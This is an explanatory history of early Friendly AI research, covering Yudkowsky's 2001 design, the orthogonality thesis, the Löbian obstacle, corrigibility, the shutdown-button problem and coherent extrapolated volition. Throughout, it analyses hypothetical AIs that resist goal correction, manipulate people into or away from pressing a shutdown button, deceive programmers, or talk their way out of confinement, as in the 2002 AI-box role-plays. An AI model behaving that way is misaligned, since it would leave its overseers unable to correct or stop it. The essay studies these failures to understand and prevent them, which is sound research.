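Bostrom warns, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, that a pause could push the work underground or towards less scrupulous groups. Unlike Yudkowsky, he treats this as one of many risks to weigh, and he doesn't claim that his models are enough to decide what governments should do.

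The largest omission in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, although in 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of later generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found this focus very uncharacteristic of him, and pointed out that in some versions of the model an immediate launch is optimal even at a 95 per cent risk of doom. When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, he warned that it left out other important factors, and said that the companion analysis of existential risk might never get done.

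## How Friendly AI turned from part of that plan into a reason for caution

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, who provided its initial funding, and Sabine Stoeckel. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which quotes the institute's tax filings, its original purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

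Yudkowsky did not yet have a detailed theory of how to make an AI Friendly. His main technical text was "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design paper for a seed AI that he had first published in 1998 and was still revising. In September 2000 he took what he expected to be a short break from it to write a "small subpaper" on Friendly AI. He circulated a first version the following April and reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that it was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of the design paper. Version 1.0 came out separately in June as *Creating Friendly AI*.

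### The design

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendliness by outward behaviour. The behaviour had to last however far the AI advanced, so he ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying limited or believing something false. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could constrain an AI by force. In 2002 he played a confined AI in two role-playing experiments, and both times the volunteer gatekeeper let him out. The results fitted his assumption, though two volunteers are little evidence about a real machine.

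If force does not work, the AI has to want to be Friendly. Yudkowsky thought genie stories had taught people to worry about the wrong problem, how to word a command so precisely that a hostile listener cannot twist it. A person who decides to cross the street does not worry about taking "crossing" to mean paving it over, because the same mind holds both the wish and the understanding of it. Yudkowsky wanted to build the AI with this understanding too.

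Friendliness would be the only goal the AI valued for its own sake. It would value other things only as far as it predicted they would lead to Friendliness. For example, it would improve itself because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a separate goal, even if they wanted the AI to spend most of its time on it. He advised them to work out why they wanted that and give the AI the same reason.

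If the programmers describe Friendliness wrongly, the AI may resist correction. Suppose an AI has three goals and is certain of them all, and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it prevents the change and only two if it allows it. Preventing the change better serves its present goals, so it will resist. This is the same reasoning as in the Gandhi argument, but here it is a problem for the programmers, because the third goal may be the one they got wrong.

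Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI treat its goals as approximations. It would assume that Friendliness exists, that its current description of Friendliness is incomplete, and that any part of that description might be mistaken. The AI would then have its own reason to accept corrections. It would treat what the programmers typed as evidence about the right goals, comparing how likely they were to type a statement if it was true with how likely they were to type it if it was false.

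The Singularity Institute's short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes an AI that paints cars green in a factory whose managers later decide they want red ones. Yudkowsky's book gives a numerical example about an unnamed behaviour, and its numbers fit this case well. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent confident that painting cars green is Friendly. It can then picture 100,000 possible situations, divided as follows.

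| What the programmers type | Green is right | Green is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Green is right" | 72,000 | 100 |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 |
| "Green is wrong" | 9 | 9,000 |

A programmer now types that green is wrong. Only the 9,009 situations in the bottom row are still possible, and green is wrong in 9,000 of them. The AI's confidence that its goal is mistaken therefore rises from 10 to 99.9 per cent, so it stops painting cars green and asks what colour they should be. An AI certain of its goal would have tried to prevent the correction, reasoning that accepting it would lead to fewer green cars.

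The correction is so effective because the AI expects its programmers to condemn a correct goal only once in 10,000 cases, which gives the 9 in the table. If it expected them to do so once in ten cases, the 9 would become 9,000, and the same correction would raise its doubt only to 50 per cent. A machine much smarter than its programmers might well decide that they are wrong that often.

Yudkowsky dealt with part of this problem by telling programmers never to exaggerate, because an AI that finds one in five of their "99 per cent certain" statements to be false will learn to read "99" as "80". He admitted that the scheme is partly circular, since the AI trusts the programmers' statements partly because they have told it to. He thought the AI could test their reliability itself, but conceded that if it came to regard their statements as worthless, they might be unable to reassure it.

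The AI also had to keep track of where its goals came from. Yudkowsky illustrated this with four imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In the first, the AI treats its goals as fixed and sees no reason to listen when he protests. In the second, the programmers have patched it to regard his satisfaction with its goals as the real goal, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. In the third, it understands that its goals are supposed to result from what a sane programmer wants, and that his words matter only because they are usually a good guide to that. It gives up the mistaken goal as soon as he objects, but by then it has transformed the Midwest. In the fourth, it has further safeguards and asks first, because a ten-second delay does little harm if the AI is right and prevents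 a great deal of harm if it is wrong.

The third conversation shows how tracing the causes of its goals helps an AI that is already uncertain about them. An AI that knows it has a goal only because a programmer typed something can see that a mistake by the programmer would undermine the goal, even without separate evidence against the goal itself.

Finally, an AI might tamper with its own measure of success, a failure that AI researchers call wireheading. If the AI aims to achieve whatever its memory contains under the heading "Friendliness", it can succeed by overwriting the entry with something trivial. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim instead at something in the outside world that the entry describes imperfectly. Overwriting the entry would then not help the AI achieve its goal, just as editing its record of the sky's colour wouldn't turn the sky green.

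He also thought that an AI could learn from failure without any equivalent of pain or pleasure, so it would not need a separate reward signal that it might take control of. In his example, an AI has the goal of causing a loud noise. It has learned that thunder follows lightning, so it flashes its monitor, with 80 per cent confidence that flashes cause noise. No noise follows, and its confidence drops to 17 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a second failure would lower it to about 1 per cent, and another flash would no longer be worth the small effort.

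This design was for a mind that nobody knew how to build, and Yudkowsky warned that someone could easily implement it in name only. A programmer might attach numbers to a set of goals and call them probabilities, even though they only determined how strongly the AI pursued each goal. The AI's real goal would then probably be whatever event raised or lowered the numbers, and it would have a strong incentive to cause that event itself.

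### Still a plan to build soon

In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute concluded that AI projects should start to include Friendliness immediately, but it did not yet suggest that any of them should wait. It estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with creating the AI in the first place. It compared Friendliness to the year 2000 bug, since four-digit years are easy to include if programmers think of them in advance and much harder to add afterwards. The institute also believed that people could create true AI in ten years, though it admitted that this was not a conservative estimate.

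The institute even found new reasons for speed. It argued that AI is the only invention that people can, in theory, give a conscience, and that a Friendly AI is more likely to help humanity develop nanotechnology safely than the reverse. It also argued that work on Friendly AI should not be put off too long, because faster computers make AI easier to create but do not make Friendly AI any easier. This last argument holds only if research on Friendliness makes little progress in the meantime. If ten years of theory would make the problem easier, that benefit of waiting must be weighed against the danger from better hardware.

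The institute acted on these beliefs in July 2001, a month after version 1.0 of the book came out, when it began developing a programming language named Flare to help create the AI. In the book's policy chapter, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign.

### How Yudkowsky remembered his change of mind

Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of what happened next in a series of blog posts from September 2008. He wrote them partly to teach readers how to think, and he makes an example of his past selves, whom he calls "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on. He warned that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was no longer sure of the order of events or the years they happened. The website Read the Sequences hosts a later edition with some changes, such as calling the institute MIRI even in 2001, twelve years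 before it took that name.

According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky's mistake began with the argument that a superintelligence would find the meaning of life if there was one, and that the possibility that there was none could be ignored. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1997 he had thought of "should" as a force that binds any mind that discovers it. He had therefore assumed, without noticing, that an argument that could move every possible mind would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". This is a reasonable diagnosis of his mistake, and his memory of the argument seems accurate, because he had used it in *Singularity Analysis* in 1998.

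Yudkowsky only later came to see the arrival of nanotechnology as a deadline for AI. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 with fellow enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. When some of them spoke of impregnable diamond walls, he replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb. During the argument he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He concluded that people had to develop AI at full speed, before nanotechnology, although he had already wanted to do so at full speed. The deadline could still have been a good reason to hurry, but since he had reached his conclusion without it, he would probably have kept the plan even if someone had refuted the argument for the deadline.

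Yudkowsky's first real doubt came in 2000, as he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own argument he could ignore this preference, since nothing would be right or wrong if life had no meaning. But it would give those people a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of a fight over the singularity. He also thought of Atkins, who was funding the institute and presumably wanted to live whether or not life had a meaning. It seemed wrong to him to take Atkins's money for a machine that might disregard that wish.

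So Yudkowsky began to design a fallback morality for a superintelligence that found no purpose of its own. Looking back in 2008, he thought that his reasons for starting had hardly mattered, and that the important change was having to work out in technical detail how to put a morality into a machine, instead of leaving the job to a mysterious essence of rightness. The date is plausible, since he started the subpaper on Friendly AI in September 2000.

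In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky described the Friendly AI of 2001 as a contingency plan. It let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then a 20 per cent chance, without facing the whole mistake. He gave up the idea of an open-source AI project, but he still argued against government control, favoured openness over secrecy, and meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. He later thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything, because his plans had all assumed that AI could not be dangerous.

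The texts from 2001 are consistent with Yudkowsky's later account of the hurry, but they fit less well with his description of Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He wrote near the beginning of *Creating Friendly AI* that the future of humanity was at stake and that the bad consequences of failure could be arbitrarily large. He may have taken the danger more seriously at the time than he later remembered, or he may have been more confident in private than in print.

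But he had not completely abandoned the old view. He imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if every programmer had got it wrong, and he hoped that improved minds would largely converge in their moral philosophy. *Creating Friendly AI* presents this convergence as something a designer has to arrange, whereas in the case for haste it was supposed to follow from intelligence alone.

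### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

*My Naturalistic Awakening* attributes the turning point partly to a science-fiction story. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a paper on human intelligence that contrasted human foresight with the blindness of natural selection. A reader, Emil Gilliam, suggested that Yudkowsky's idea of an AI was still very close to a human mind. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was trying to write a story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to happen. The effect neither thinks nor evolves, but everything needed to bring about the outcome has to happen.

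He now had three very different things that steer events towards particular results, and he saw that each was an optimisation process, which he defined as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". In an AI, such a process would need a model that connects possible actions with their outcomes, and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. The model doesn't determine the ranking, so the same machinery with a different utility function would steer the world somewhere else just as effectively.

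Yudkowsky then looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997. He thought the design, as far as it made sense at all, would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. One would expect roughly this from a machine that gathers resources for a purpose it never finds.

The general idea is now known as the orthogonality thesis, a name Bostrom gave it in 2012. The thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Some combinations fail because a very simple mind may be unable to represent a complicated goal, and a mind whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

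The thesis is weaker than people often suppose. It is a claim about which combinations are possible, not a prediction that real AI systems will have random or hostile goals. It is also compatible with an objective morality that a superintelligence understands better than humans do but has no interest in acting on. Yudkowsky later wrote a story about an alien species whose members eat their own children. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* cites the aliens' morality as an example of one that its holders endorse on reflection and keep even after becoming able to change it. The story illustrates the possibility but is not evidence for it.

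Some philosophers would reply that nobody can fully understand that an action is right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence with indifferent goals would have a gap in its moral understanding. But this gap need not make it any worse at engineering, strategy or persuasion. It could still kill everyone, so whether it counts as fully intelligent matters little for safety.

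A more practical objection is that Yudkowsky's picture assumes that one can replace an AI's utility function without changing the rest of the machine. Minds need not work that way. Humans do not seem to have a separate list of final goals, and what they want changes as they learn. If an AI acquired its knowledge and its goals together, some combinations might be much more likely than others. But that would fall far short of the assurance Yudkowsky had relied on, that any superintelligence would be good no matter how people built it.

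The orthogonality thesis removes only that assurance from the case for haste. It has no bearing on whether somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, whether nanotechnological weapons are coming, how many people die each day, or whether a ban would drive research into secrecy.

However, some of these beliefs no longer support haste. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would not save the people who die each day, and it might be no safer than the weapons it was supposed to forestall. Delay could also be useful, since people could spend the time learning how to give the machine the right goals.

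Even so, the thesis alone is not a reason to slow down. In 2001 Yudkowsky already thought that designers had to make an AI Friendly deliberately, but he wanted to start as soon as possible because he expected this to take little extra effort. To favor slowing down, he also had to believe that Friendliness was difficult, that a mistake would probably be fatal, and that he did not yet know how to avoid one.

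### The decision to stop

Yudkowsky reached that conclusion in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". This was hard to say, partly because AI researchers respected people who had code or would have it as soon as someone paid them, and he had absorbed the same attitude. He had also never really felt that the future could be lost. He had known that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but believed that if humanity survived, the singularity would happen and the resulting AI would be too intelligent to go wrong.

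He also stopped measuring himself against other projects. He had argued earlier that someone had to go ahead with the best ideas available, or a more careless group would get there first. He now thought that even the best project in the world could build a machine that kills everyone, and that being better than its rivals would not prevent this. He compared the situation to ground that may contain a landmine. There are many clever arguments for stepping on it, but the only safe policy is to refuse until one positively knows it is clear.

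This policy makes sense for someone working alone, but one person's restraint protects no one if others are about to build an AI that will kill everybody. The AI researcher Shane Legg raised a version of this worry in the comments on the original post. He thought the first powerful AI would probably exist before anyone had solved Friendliness. Another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the field had no place for people who were still trying to understand the problem. He pointed out that many academics did this work and that it was commonly called theoretical AI research.

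Texts from the time confirm that Yudkowsky's thinking changed, but they don't show a sudden break. One commenter quoted a passage he wrote on 9 December 2002, either just before or just after the decision. In it he said that he would like organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, but that nobody was willing to pay the hundred million dollars a year it would take, and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He evidently still felt short of time. According to Timelines, he wrote in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book about rationality. The institute cancelled Flare the same year.

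The new way of thinking is clear by May 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

### The institute's stated purpose

US nonprofits state their main purpose on a tax form each year, so the institute's filings can be used to check how its aims changed without relying on anyone's memory. Timelines gives four successive versions of the institute's statement.

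| First used | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support research and a research community |
| 2010 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support such a community, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
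| 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice, and by building such an intelligence "as necessary" |

The filings suggest that the institute changed much more slowly than Yudkowsky did. It kept its original purpose through 2006, about four years after he says he decided to stop. This is weak evidence, because an organisation can copy the same sentence onto its form every year. The 2007 version is stronger evidence, because somebody rewrote the purpose and still put building an AI first.

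Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007, and in 2008 the institute helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence. It was therefore already paying other people to write code when Yudkowsky published his reasons for not being ready to do so. Yudkowsky and the institute may have disagreed about how dangerous such early work was, or the institute may have wanted to support more than one approach. It later gave OpenCog less attention, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010, the year the word "theory" first appeared in the statement of purpose.

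By 2013 the institute, under its new name, had put building an AI last on its list, to be done only if necessary. In April of that year its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. But the institute had not given up its original ambition. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), recorded that October, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and that the institute's mission was therefore to "just go do it". The first step was to find people who could map out all the remaining theoretical problems, and enough money to pay them.

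## How the expectation of a single decisive event shaped Friendly AI research

Most of the theoretical problems that MIRI wanted to map in 2013 follow from the assumption of a single decisive event. Researchers expected self-improvement to make superintelligence arrive suddenly, so they had to ask how a machine could keep rewriting itself without losing its goals. If people could not undo a mistake, the builders needed something close to proof that they had made none, or a machine that would still accept correction. And if one machine's goals would shape everyone's future, somebody had to decide whose values it should serve.

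Yudkowsky drew several of these connections himself in 2004, when he recalled how he had first approached the problem. He had started by asking, "What if the programmers don't get it right on the first try?" A self-modifying AI with fixed goals would not let anyone change them, so he needed goals that people could still correct as the AI rewrote itself. He also assumed that writing the first superintelligence would give a programmer "no special moral privileges". He was less explicit about why the institute came to rely so heavily on mathematical proof, so that connection is partly an inference.

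### Keeping the same goals through self-improvement

In the same text, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three tasks: keeping a self-modifying AI's goals constant, choosing something good for it to do, and finding a way to specify goals that does not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought the last task was the hardest. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He considered keeping the goals constant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".

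A small chance of error matters more in a machine that rewrites itself many times. If a seed AI rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of damaging its goals, the chance that the goals survive every rewrite is about 37 per cent. With a one in a million chance of damage each time, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent. Programmers could normally test each version and restore an earlier one. But a machine that becomes superintelligent within days leaves little time for tests, and once its goals have changed, it may not let anyone restore an earlier version.

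This arithmetic is a reconstruction, but it fits what Yudkowsky wrote. His list of comparatively easy ways to wipe out the human species includes self-modification that works by chance, such as directed evolution. He contrasted this with deductive self-improvement, which would preserve the AI's goals with nearly 100 per cent probability. Deductive self-improvement would be just as deadly if the programmers had misunderstood the goal they were preserving.

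In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a paper on a simplified version of the problem. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they had refined the work at two MIRI workshops. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

An agent that acts only when it can prove, in some logical system *T*, that the action is safe might consider building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them out itself, it would have little need for a successor. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will do only what *T* proves safe, that whatever *T* proves safe is safe, and that the successor will therefore be safe. But the agent can't prove that whatever *T* proves safe is safe,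 even though it already relies on *T* for its own decisions.

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives it for any system at least as powerful as the standard axioms of arithmetic:

If *T* proves "if *X* is provable in *T*, then *X*", then *T* proves *X*.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system *T* can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only about statements that it can already prove, although one might expect a trustworthy system to prove this about every statement. For example, if *T* could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

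The agent can therefore prove "if *T* proves that digging here is safe, then digging here is safe" only if it can already prove that digging here is safe. It can't give its successor general permission to act on proofs that the agent has not already found, even if the successor is an exact copy. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the point about a machine that rewrites its own code, which cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

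The obvious remedy, giving the agent a stronger system consisting of *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, works for only a limited number of generations. The agent can approve a successor that uses plain *T*, but that successor lacks the extra axiom and can only approve something weaker still. If an agent starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, its descendants run out of them after ten generations. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each generation to be more capable.

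Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around this obstacle for agents that deal in proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* summarises each as an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power set at the start. But any machine in the real world must deal in probabilities, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a crude extension to agents that do so. They left the general problem open.

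*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a broader objection. Before an agent can prove anything about the world, it has to assume probabilities for what its environment is like and how reliable its memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. The objection holds for proofs that an action is safe, which can't be more certain than their premises. It is less damaging to research on the Löbian obstacle, because an agent that can't trust its successor's logic has a problem even with a perfect picture of the world.

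In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI took a different approach and asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. A sensible reasoner who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to that digit being 7, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues treated the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements, and required that no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

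They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement, and that its beliefs become consistent in the long run and reflect patterns before it can prove the individual cases. The algorithm also comes to trust its own future beliefs in a probabilistic sense, which is roughly the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that insists on proof. But the guarantees put little limit on how long any of this takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The algorithm also doesn't determine how an agent should act. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of such problems, lists in its bibliography a 2017 post by Garrabrant, "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory".

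The expectation of self-improving machines led MIRI to the Löbian obstacle, but the obstacle doesn't depend on that expectation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can reason about its own reasoning. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers base most of their models of agency on these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

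### Being right the first time

Builders who get only one attempt can try to avoid all mistakes or build a machine whose mistakes people can still correct. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputed that anyone could avoid all mistakes. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, believed it was airtight, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. He thought that switching the AI on would still have a more than 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

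Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who compared the task with cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that a definition might be exactly what the programmers intended and still be catastrophic, and that the AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that shows only after the AI has changed its surroundings. He described the plan as "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiments to test the theory first.

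He admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90 per cent estimate, but his objection is awkward for anyone who accepts the single-event assumption. The more sudden and irreversible the event, the less anyone can test a theory beforehand, and the less reason there is to trust it. The objection makes the other option, a machine that people can correct, look much more attractive, though it doesn't justify building the machine without a theory.

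*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues including Yudkowsky, calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such an AI must at least tolerate being switched off or altered, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and should repair broken safety measures or report them. Any machines it builds must also be corrigible. The paper treats failure to make an AI corrigible as reason enough to give up a project.

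Friendly AI research relied openly on the claim that mistakes could become irreversible. Programmers today can stop a faulty program and change it however they like, but a system that surpasses human intelligence might be able to prevent them from doing so, and they are unlikely to have specified its complicated goals perfectly on the first try. This argument includes no claim about a fast takeoff or a race to be first.

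Yudkowsky's 2001 design had tried to solve this problem by making the AI uncertain about its goals. Soares and colleagues explained why uncertainty may not be enough. Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising every human's internal satisfaction, and its programmers assume they can tell it when they are dissatisfied. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, then resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people but has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. The 2001 design was supposed to leave the whole description of Friendliness open to doubt. Fourteen years later, Soares and colleagues wrote that nobody was close to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed.

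They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because an AI that would gain from deceiving people would search for ways to mislead them that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A better design would give the AI no reason to deceive anyone.

### The coin and the button

Soares and colleagues studied a simple version of the problem, using an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone pressed the button, but not to cause or prevent the press. They also wanted it to make sure that any machine it built would obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

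A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If an agent gets 10 for achieving its normal goal and 2 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it gets 20 for shutting down, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously on purpose.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) started from a more dramatic version of the problem, in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would simply take control of the detonator. Armstrong asked what would happen if it were indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues tested, the agent receives compensation whenever someone presses the button:

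compensation = (expected value of the normal goal if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down if someone does)

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

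| Action | Expected value if the button stays unpressed | Value if it is pressed, with compensation | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent only watches, whether the button is pressed is unrelated to the coin, so the agent expects 5 either way. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10. The compensation matches this value, so the agent also values a pressed button at 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

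Indifference also gives the agent no reason to make other machines respond to the button. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the building is worth 100 to the agent, and making the machinery respond to the button lowers that value by 1. If the agent skips this step and someone presses the button, the machinery keeps running, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown goal. But the compensation is then 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent still ends up with 100. It would have ended up with 99 if it had made the machinery stoppable, so it will not accept even a small loss to do this, however dangerous the machinery is.

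The authors thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might solve the problem with the arm. They were less hopeful about the mechanism itself, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also causes this failure. They noted that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure but still leads the agent to accept bad gambles. They concluded that the problem was "wide open".

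Philosophers have since taken up the shutdown problem. Thornley, at Oxford, regards it as an engineering problem to which decision theorists can contribute. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein argues that this is not so serious, because a machine that can reach the button can press it itself. The worry is greater for a machine that can't reach the button but can influence the people who can.

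### Whose values the first system should serve

A machine can keep its goals and accept correction, and still serve only the people who built it. If the first superintelligence were such a machine and had the power to reshape the world, its builders would become the world's rulers. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that, so he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the machine's goal instead.

Yudkowsky explained "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but not his volition, which is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. "Extrapolated" means the AI would also work out what people would want if they thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred plans to murder someone out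 of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred and would later be horrified by what he had done, the murder is not part of his volition. "Coherent" means the AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

Yudkowsky at first wanted the AI to need more agreement to do something than to prevent something. It would also give less weight to wishes that were hard to predict, that contradicted each other, or that people would not recognise as their own. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

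CEV was only supposed to be a starting point. The AI would use it to find out what humanity would want to run in its place, which might be a different kind of AI or none at all. Yudkowsky preferred this to a fixed list of moral principles because such a list would preserve its authors' errors. People once accepted slavery as normal, and future generations may find something people do today equally horrifying. He complained that everybody else who proposed principles for AI had forgotten to include an escape clause.

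Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the machine. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. He asked himself what advice he would give them, and resolved to follow it too. Neither side would want the other to write its values into the machine, but both might accept an extrapolation that included everyone. This argument would persuade only people who were already afraid of being wrong, and he admitted he didn't know whether two such cautious projects would still have something to fight over.

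He was unusually open about his doubts in the text. Two days after writing the first version, he decided that he had confused the rules for starting the process with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He left the confusion in and added that he might abandon CEV altogether in 2005. He was also unsure whether extrapolation would bring out the best in people. He saw "a real possibility" that only 20 per cent of them would turn out to be kind and that the rest would allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings.

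One reader, Christian Rovner, objected that CEV could let a majority coerce everyone else, regardless of their supposed rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about rights only from people, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected giving each person an AI that follows only that person's volition, because that arrangement cannot change its own rules, while a collective process can decide to give people such individual control.

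These replies still leave the programmers with the power to decide who counts as a person at the start, how to extrapolate, and how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". CEV also faces practical objections. The AI might need models of people so detailed that the models became conscious. And if informed and reflective people continued to disagree about important matters, CEV would leave those matters open, even though they may be the ones on which guidance is most needed.

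As a safeguard for CEV, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the AI, and perhaps try again twice with a different starting point, but they could not steer it. At some point they would have to set it "irrevocably in motion" and give up any special role. This loss of control was partly deliberate, because Yudkowsky thought that programmers who could redirect the machine at any time would be in charge of the world. That makes CEV hard to combine with corrigibility, which requires somebody to keep the power to correct the machine.

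Yudkowsky did not want people to spend much time arguing about what a Friendly AI should do. He thought such arguments were fun but useless until someone knew how to give an AI any goal at all. On the SL4 mailing list, he made people donate $10 to the Singularity Institute before they could speculate about the results of Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) for 48 hours, or $1,000 to do so until the singularity.

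### Would an adviser be safer?

Karnofsky thought that much of this research might be unnecessary, because he distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool: it scores many routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Since most software keeps calculation separate from action, Karnofsky expected that people could build a very intelligent AI as a tool and ask it for advice about Friendliness before anyone built an agent. A tool would also let people test a set of goals safely, which might remove the need for one enormous bet.

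He answered the obvious objections by arguing that self-improvement need not produce an agent, because programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. He also argued that if reckless people built agents to win a race, they would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

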